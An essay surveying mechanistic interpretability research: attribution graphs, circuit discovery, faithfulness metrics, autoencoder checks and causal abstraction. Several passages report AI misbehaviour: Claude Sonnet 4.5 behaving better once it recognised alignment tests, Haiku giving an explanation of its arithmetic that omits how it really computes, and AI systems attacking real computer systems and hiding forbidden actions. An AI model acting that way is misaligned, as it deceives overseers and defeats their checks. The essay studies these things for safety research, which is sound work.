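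When asked how it had got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the answer it gave in that conversation contained the same kinds of feature as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. But the finding depends partly on the absence of a carrying step from the graph, which is incomplete and so cannot rule one out. The interventions firmly establish only that Haiku uses the two pathways, which its explanation omits.

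### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. The researchers reasonably call these cases existence proofs. One good example of planning is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan, but it does not show how often they do.

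The error nodes account for a substantial part of the computation. In Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error of the best transcoder was 21.7 per cent. The transcoder can do much worse on text unlike its training data. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text like this, so the method works poorly on some of the prompts where an explanation would be most useful.

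Freezing attention removes a different part of the explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It does not show why a head attended to that token, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. The same problem arose when Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark correct options, and interventions confirmed that these affect the answer. It is still unclear how the model decides which option to mark.

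Another gap is that standard graphs show only active features. Haiku has features that promote saying it cannot answer, which are on by default, and a familiar name switches them off. To explain why the model confidently invents a fact, a researcher may need to know what switched those features off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. This method works when a researcher already suspects which comparison to make.

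A graph for one prompt also doesn't give a rule for others. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although many features promote that word in particular contexts. They also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but much less reliable as a substitute for testing them.

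### One circuit, several mechanisms

To explain more than one prompt, researchers can search for a circuit that handles a whole dataset. Patching every connection separately is slow, because a model with 100,000 connections needs 100,000 runs for each prompt. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every connection from a few runs, by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate is less accurate when the output does not change linearly with the activation, so newer versions average the slope over several points. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used such a version on Llama 3.1 8B and a similar-sized Qwen model, both about sixty times the size of GPT-2 small.

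These searches average each connection's score over the whole dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections, which makes sense only if the model handles every example the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when it does not by mixing addition problems with questions about what a certain box contained, given a list of objects in labelled boxes. Each circuit kept the top 5 per cent of Llama's connections. A circuit scores 1 if it preserves the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 if it does no better than no circuit.

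| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's examples, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet the mixed dataset produced one circuit that scores well on both, and a researcher could not tell from those scores that it combines two mechanisms. The overlap in connections shows this, since 98 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections also belong to at least one of the separate circuits. The mixed circuit also did better on boxes than the circuit from boxes alone, which suggests that the search does not always find the best 5 per cent.

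Different examples of a single task may need different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object in question, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of indirect-object variants transferred in both directions, so researchers should be cautious about describing any one circuit as the only way GPT-2 identifies indirect objects.

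One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. The circuits that failed in both directions still shared many connections. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, still to be tested, about where the mechanisms differ.

### Why research teams changed their aims

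The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) still lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. By then, two of the leading teams had moved away from trying to explain whole models.

When Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with progress in reverse-engineering, including their own. The errors of sparse dictionaries showed no sign of going away. Models had also begun to reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, so explaining one token covered less and less of what people wanted to understand.

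Nanda, Smith and colleagues take their main example of a better approach from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda, Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers can do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. They acknowledge that it is hard to show whether such a change comes from reduced awareness of the test or from side effects of the steering.

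Some researchers now want every project to include a "proxy task", a test with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it. But proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such models but miss a model that lies without writing this.

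Jack Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting a model's unstated misaligned intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. DeepMind's reasons included the poor results of the old methods, while Lindsey mostly cites urgent new uses for interpretability. Neither argument shows that full understanding is impossible.

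*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing to seek an understanding of how models work, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail, and their knowledge is more likely to apply to future models. The essay also cites progress since the indirect-object circuit, which has two dozen or more heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI found these circuits in new models it trained to be easier to interpret, and the essay offers only a guess that the technique will extend to existing models.

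A commenter on the essay objects that to answer every question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would change the answer, which would require understanding the model in all its detail. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but now thinks that self-repair makes even those hard in practice. Cammarata is more hopeful, because he thinks researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without a replacement model. According to the OpenAI essay, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that researchers can think of, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones.

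## Testing explanations for faithfulness

In most of these weaker tests, researchers take an explanation that names certain words or components, remove either those parts or all the others, and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. The meaning of the score depends on what they substitute for the removed parts and on how well a wrong explanation would have scored.

### Deleting the words that are said to matter

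Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 that "The plot is a waste of two hours" is a negative review, and an explanation names "waste" as the deciding word. Deleting "waste" lowers the probability to 0.60, while keeping only "waste" lowers it to 0.90. In *ERASER* (2020), Jay DeYoung and colleagues call the first drop, 0.35, the explanation's comprehensiveness and the second, 0.05, its sufficiency. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a sufficiency score near zero.

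Deleting "waste" leaves "The plot is a of two hours", which is not English, and the probability may fall for that reason alone, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledged. Deleting another word for comparison helps only a little, because it may damage the grammar less. Without "two", for example, "The plot is a waste of hours" is still a normal sentence.

Keeping only the chosen words produces even stranger text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Shi Feng and colleagues gave a model a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" They repeatedly removed the least important word from the question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Only "did" remained, and the model's confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. By the sufficiency test, "did" is an excellent explanation of the answer. The score doesn't show whether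 the model barely used the question or behaves erratically on fragments.

Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem for image models by deleting the supposedly important pixels from the training images too, then training a new model on the altered images. Several popular ways of ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking. But this method tests a new model instead of the one that needed explaining, and the new model may have learned to use whatever the deletion left behind. Another option is to replace "waste" with a word like "summary", which keeps the sentence grammatical. The score then measures only what "waste" contributes compared with "summary".

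### How a circuit gets its score

Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it is faithful, complete and minimal. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for that behaviour, including backups. To check this, they remove the same few parts from the circuit and from the whole model and see whether both get worse by the same amount. A circuit is minimal if removing any part changes its performance, at least once that part's backups are also removed.

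The whole model is always faithful and complete, so those two standards are useful only alongside minimality. A circuit can be faithful and minimal without being complete. If a model has two routes to "Austin", a circuit with only the Texas route reproduces the answer. But when that route is removed, the circuit fails, while the whole model still answers "Austin" by the other route. Completeness can rarely be checked in full. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, so a full check would require testing the removal of more than 67 million sets of heads.

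Most papers therefore report faithfulness, often as a ratio:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(baseline)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(baseline))

Here *m* might be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the baseline is the model's score with everything ablated. If the circuit scores 3.1, the full model 3.5 and the baseline 0.2, the ratio is 2.9 / 3.3, or 88 per cent. With a baseline of 2.0, the same circuit and model scores would give 1.1 / 1.5, or 73 per cent.

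*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) calculates this ratio for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One of its two scores is the area between that curve and a perfect 100 per cent, so zero is best. This score also reflects minimality, because a method does well only if its small circuits are faithful. A ratio above 100 per cent worsens the score, since a circuit that favours "Mary" more strongly than the model does isn't a faithful copy of it.

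An average can hide this kind of error. A circuit that scores 150 per cent on one prompt and 26 per cent on another averages 88 per cent, although it exaggerates the model's preference on the first and loses most of it on the second. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the indirect-object circuit's scores also varied widely across prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such scores can arise when the full model has hardly any preference. If the model favours "Mary" by 0.01 and the circuit favours "Mary" by 1, the circuit scores 10,000 per cent.

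The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, the circuit's is 3 and 1.5, and the baseline is zero. The circuit then recovers 50 per cent of the model's preference on the first prompt and 150 per cent on the second, for an average of 100 per cent. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.25 / 3.5, or 64 per cent. The original study of the indirect-object circuit averaged the preferences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they averaged the percentages.

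### One circuit, many scores

Kevin Wang and colleagues originally reported that the indirect-object circuit recovers 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name. They measured this by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences containing three different names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different procedures. The score rose substantially when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, and the median was well over 100 per cent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. The score fell when they used activations from another sentence instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

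These choices change what the circuit has to do. An average over sentences that all call for a name preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. With zeros, the circuit must also work out that a name comes next. Neither version is wrong, but a figure of 87 per cent means little without knowing the procedure, and the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared used seven different ones.

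### Circuits that change with the sample

A score describes one circuit, and slightly different prompts might have produced a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date with a later year. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number in at least one of them, so identical circuits have an overlap of 1.

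Much of the variation between circuits comes from the model itself. When researchers measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the fast estimate that most circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The researchers then resampled the same prompts 100 times, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each sample. The circuits' average overlap was 0.56, compared with 0.79 when the researchers generated new prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased the old ones.

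Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts with repeats changes a circuit more than paraphrasing them does. One reason may be that each resample contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts. The averages also cover different tasks, because the figure for paraphrases leaves out subject-verb agreement.

Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On the date task, one search of the instruction-tuned Llama found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, though they were about equally good by one measure, disagreeing with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts. The indirect-object results for the same model are less informative because poor circuits can be expected to differ from one another, and these circuits, which had between 3 and 12 connections, disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent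 of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. They acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit could have a stable core and peripheral connections that keep changing.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

If a circuit explains how a model does addition, it should be much the same from one sum to the next and matter more for addition than for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a question about an object's colour, easy science questions and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10 per cent of the model's parts as that example's circuit. They then defined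 the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons. They scored the parts using both attribution patching and relevance patching, which follows a different rule for passing importance back through the layers.

| Parts and scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
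|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. Removing the circuit for science questions hurt addition about as much as removing the addition circuit did. Circuits of neurons were task-specific but changed from example to example. Li and Subramani also tested circuits of autoencoder features in one model and found the same pattern as with neurons.

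The circuits share their large components because every task needs them. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were entire feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. Li and Subramani point out that this sharing may be real, since a model could well reuse general-purpose components across tasks. In that case the circuits are accurate but explain little about addition in particular.

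The scoring method also made a large difference. For the same task, the two methods produced circuits of heads and blocks that overlapped by 0.23 on average. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from attribution patching.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The study compared the connections between model parts, not the parts themselves. Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, although the prompts share almost no words or symbols. The models used a different circuit to write out "2 * 1 + 3" in words without solving it. Arithmetic and grammar tasks mostly had separate circuits.

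This is consistent with Li and Subramani's results, because two tasks can pass through the same feed-forward blocks along different connections. The tests also differ. Kisako and colleagues keep one task's circuit and patch everything else, whereas Li and Subramani remove the circuit, and removing a whole block damages anything that passes through it. Rai and colleagues, who also worked with connections, had likewise found that circuits did not transfer between tasks.

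### Ties and chance overlap

Whether two circuits look alike can depend on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to write the next step of simple logical proofs. One model was an ordinary network, and another had three-quarters of its weights fixed at zero. They extracted a circuit from each and listed its ten most important attention heads out of 1,024. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.67, which is about the score for two lists that share eight of their ten heads.

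But many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken the ties by taking heads in numerical order, so both lists favoured the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.03.

A high overlap can also be close to what chance would produce. When a circuit was extracted twice from the same model, the groups of connections in the two versions overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, while random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

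Some of their findings held up better. Certain parts appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine two rules but not in the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these parts from the sparse model cut its accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, but accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99 per cent. This evidence about what the parts do doesn't rely on two circuits looking alike.

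### Networks with known answers

Sheng and Fu knew the rules of the proofs but not how their models applied them. Testing an explanation against a known answer requires knowing the mechanism itself, as with the 6502 chip. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, makes such tests possible by turning a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer.

Even then, the right answer can depend on the method. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled network that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its attention heads reads each character's position directly from the input. Positions are the same in every text, so patching that connection with activations from another text changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the position information, and the network fails. An earlier study had defined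 the correct circuit by zeroing but searched for it with three methods that patch or approximate patching, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used patching to define the circuit as well as to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues includes a network trained to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task. On this network, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The benchmark also covers four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody knows these models' true circuits, so the score for them is the area described earlier, where 0 is best. The table compares five ways of ranking connections on the indirect-object task.

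| Ranking method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, slopes averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching, which the faster methods try to approximate, was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that measuring connections one at a time misses what happens when several change together. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors at both ends of a connection without changing the model, did well on the known circuit but hardly better than random on Qwen.

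A good result on a known circuit is weak evidence that a method will work on an ordinary model, and a bad result doesn't rule the method out. Scores on known circuits measure whether a method finds the right connections, while scores on ordinary models measure whether the connections it finds preserve the model's behaviour, which a wrong set can sometimes do. Compiled networks are an even easier test because they are tiny and somebody chose the job of each part. Failing on them without a good reason casts serious doubt on a method, but success doesn't show that it can handle superposition, backups or a mechanism that nobody thought of.

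Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. Researchers take the part that supposedly holds the carry from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and copy it into the run on 17 + 25. If they have found the right part, the answer should change from 42 to 32. With the best baseline method, copying the part it found in Llama 3.1 8B produced the predicted answer 65 per cent of the time, compared with up to 100 per cent when the variable was the answer to a science question. The search may have missed the carry, or Llama may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently does. Autoencoder features located variables no better than the plain entries of the activation vectors did.

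Later entrants have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped to find circuits, as did discarding components whose effects varied a lot between examples. The second result fits what Méloux and colleagues found about unstable connections. The gains in finding variables came from more flexible, non-linear maps. These gains are less convincing, because a flexible enough map can produce the predicted answers even when the model doesn't use the variable.

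In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. These designs still explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would accept as a decent reconstruction.

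The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent. That version of the problem was therefore solvable, yet one of the other designs found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The artificial data have one active feature for every five dimensions, which is more crowded than a real residual stream, so the percentages may be different there. But the result shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee finding the right features.

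### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A simple check on any method is to apply it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so an account of its learned concepts must be wrong. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which highlighted words really activated the feature.

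In many cases, particularly with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores dropped to roughly chance only when every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector. This suggests that the features scored well because a random network still gives a word like "Tuesday" much the same vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a "Tuesday" feature, and the description "the word Tuesday" is correct.

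The features were therefore real, but they came from the text rather than from anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one word or a few. The scores didn't capture this difference. Earlier work had also found clear differences between trained and random models in some settings, including Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer and a study of models trained on chess. These scores therefore can't serve as proof, but that doesn't discredit every feature that an autoencoder finds.

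Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they either froze part of the autoencoder at its random starting values or let its directions move only a little. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's output. Shi and colleagues' worry about barely trained autoencoders concerns results like these.

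The restricted autoencoder that matched full training on interpretability could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, but that left room for a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Before training, the best of Gemma's 73,728 directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. Even so, the comparison shows that the standard tests are barely sensitive to how much an autoencoder has learned.

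### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested so many spots that some passed by chance, and they published the result as a warning about uncorrected statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and needs a similar remedy. Its proposal is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how often they do as well as the real one:

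*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, also just under 0.05, so the test doesn't need much compute.

Applying the test to probes changed some familiar conclusions. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

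The results for geography were more favourable to the trained model. Earlier research had found that a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. In Pythia 160M, the token embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Adding the trained layers increased this slightly, while adding random layers reduced it to 38 per cent. By the last layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance, so the trained layers do improve the prediction, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

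When a probe fails this kind of test, it gives no good evidence that BERT's training added to the information about sentiment, so it doesn't support a claim that the model worked the sentiment out. BERT can still contain that information, because words like "waste" carry it into any network, random or not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also answers several objections. One is that better methods will solve the problem without new statistics. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as control tasks for probes, are statistical controls that researchers invented one method at a time. Another objection is that a network really does run some particular algorithm, so researchers should find it rather than fit models to data. Even then, they need evidence that favours that algorithm over its rivals. The proposal exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which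 seems right because researchers can justify examining an odd neuron without first testing many random networks.

Teams that have turned to practical tasks need to compare their probes with probes on a random network as much as teams that still hope to reverse-engineer whole models. The objection closest to current practice is that an explanation only has to be useful, so it may not matter whether a probe that catches harmful requests reflects anything the model learned. But if a probe on a random network catches them just as well, the trained model's activations have added nothing, and a simple word filter might do the same job.

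## Whether the evidence picks out a single explanation

An explanation of a network can do far better than chance on a test while other explanations do just as well. Exclusive-or, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, is a simple example of how this happens. A program can compute it as "either but not both", which is (A or B) and not (A and B). It can also compute it as "one without the other", which is (A and not B) or (B and not A). The two methods always give the same result but go through different intermediate steps.

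### Two readings of the same neurons

Suppose a small network computes exclusive-or with two neurons, *p* and *q*, in its last hidden layer, and answers yes when *p* is larger than *q*.

| Input A | Input B | *p* | *q* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 1 | no |
| off | on | 1 | 0 | yes |
| on | off | 2 | 1 | yes |
| on | on | 1 | 2 | no |

One researcher takes *p* ≥ 1 to mean "A or B" and *q* = 2 to mean "A and B", and so describes the network as computing "either but not both". A colleague takes *p* = 2 to mean "A and not B" and *q* = 0 to mean "B and not A", and so describes it as computing "one without the other". Both sets of labels are right for all four inputs. More recordings can't settle the disagreement, because there are no other inputs to record.

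Activation patching can tell the two recipes apart. Suppose the researchers turn both inputs on and replace *q* with 1, its value when both inputs are off. According to "either but not both", the network now represents "A or B" without "A and B", so it should output yes. But *p* and *q* are both 1, so it outputs no. "One without the other" predicts this correctly but fails when both inputs are off and the researchers set *q* to 0, its value when only B is on. It predicts yes, and the network again outputs no. The network actually compares two numbers, which neither recipe describes exactly.

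### Counting the rivals in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every rival explanation in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested all its possible circuits and found 85 that do the task perfectly by themselves. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, much as the two researchers did with *p* and *q*, and kept every labelling that fitted the recorded activations. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 labelled circuits.

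They also chose an algorithm first, then swapped neurons' values between runs to look for neurons that act like its intermediate steps. They counted 56 formulas for exclusive-or and tried two of them. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. These matches are more troubling than the 45,543 labellings because they passed the swapping test, which was enough to rule out both readings of *p* and *q*.

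The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches that survived swapping rose from 8 to 3,700. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, up to about four gates.

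Not all of these explanations compete. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons run it. A network that computes exclusive-or twice in parallel would yield two such explanations, and both would be true. Two explanations do conflict when they give different accounts of the same neurons. Exclusive-or also has only four inputs, apart from random noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

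### Causal abstraction

The formal standard behind these swaps is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

A variable need not sit in a single neuron. Researchers therefore usually learn a reversible map φ, which rewrites a layer's activations *h* as a new list of numbers, and reserve some of these numbers for the variable. To change the variable, they take the reserved numbers from another run, whose activations are *s*, and convert the list back:

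*h*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*h*), with the reserved numbers taken from φ(*s*))

They then check whether the network, continuing from *h*′, gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same change. The share of swaps for which the two answers match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof covers swaps that use values from runs on real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

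- The possible inputs form a list, as texts do, not a continuum.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gets the task right.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep different inputs distinguishable, if one ignores rounding. The assumption that a model can reach every answer can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

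The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm's answer itself. Each layer still identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select a state that leads to that answer. With such a map, both recipes for exclusive-or would pass every swap on *p* and *q*, even though the network implements neither.

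Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be found in practice. They tested Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for the indirect-object task whose one intermediate variable is the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. The match improved only as the model learned the task when the map was linear.

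Restricting the map therefore makes causal abstraction somewhat informative again, but the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and researchers have found features that are not stored linearly. The restriction can also change the conclusions. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, linear maps located the intermediate steps much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while non-linear maps located them in every layer. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may perform part of the computation they are meant to locate.

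Testing the map on new inputs is another defence. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training on examples can find one that also works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A match is good evidence if it uses a simple map, holds for new inputs and disappears when the network's weights are random.

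### Dissimilar circuits in GPT-2

Language models can also have different circuits that perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, then searched for a second one, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit had to work with every other connection set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Random selections of those sizes from GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 connections would share about 46.

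When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Pairs of circuits for eight other tests of grammar and code overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task, all of them active in normal use. The experiments don't establish all of this, because a search that switches connections on and off until the task works can put together a route that the intact model doesn't rely on.

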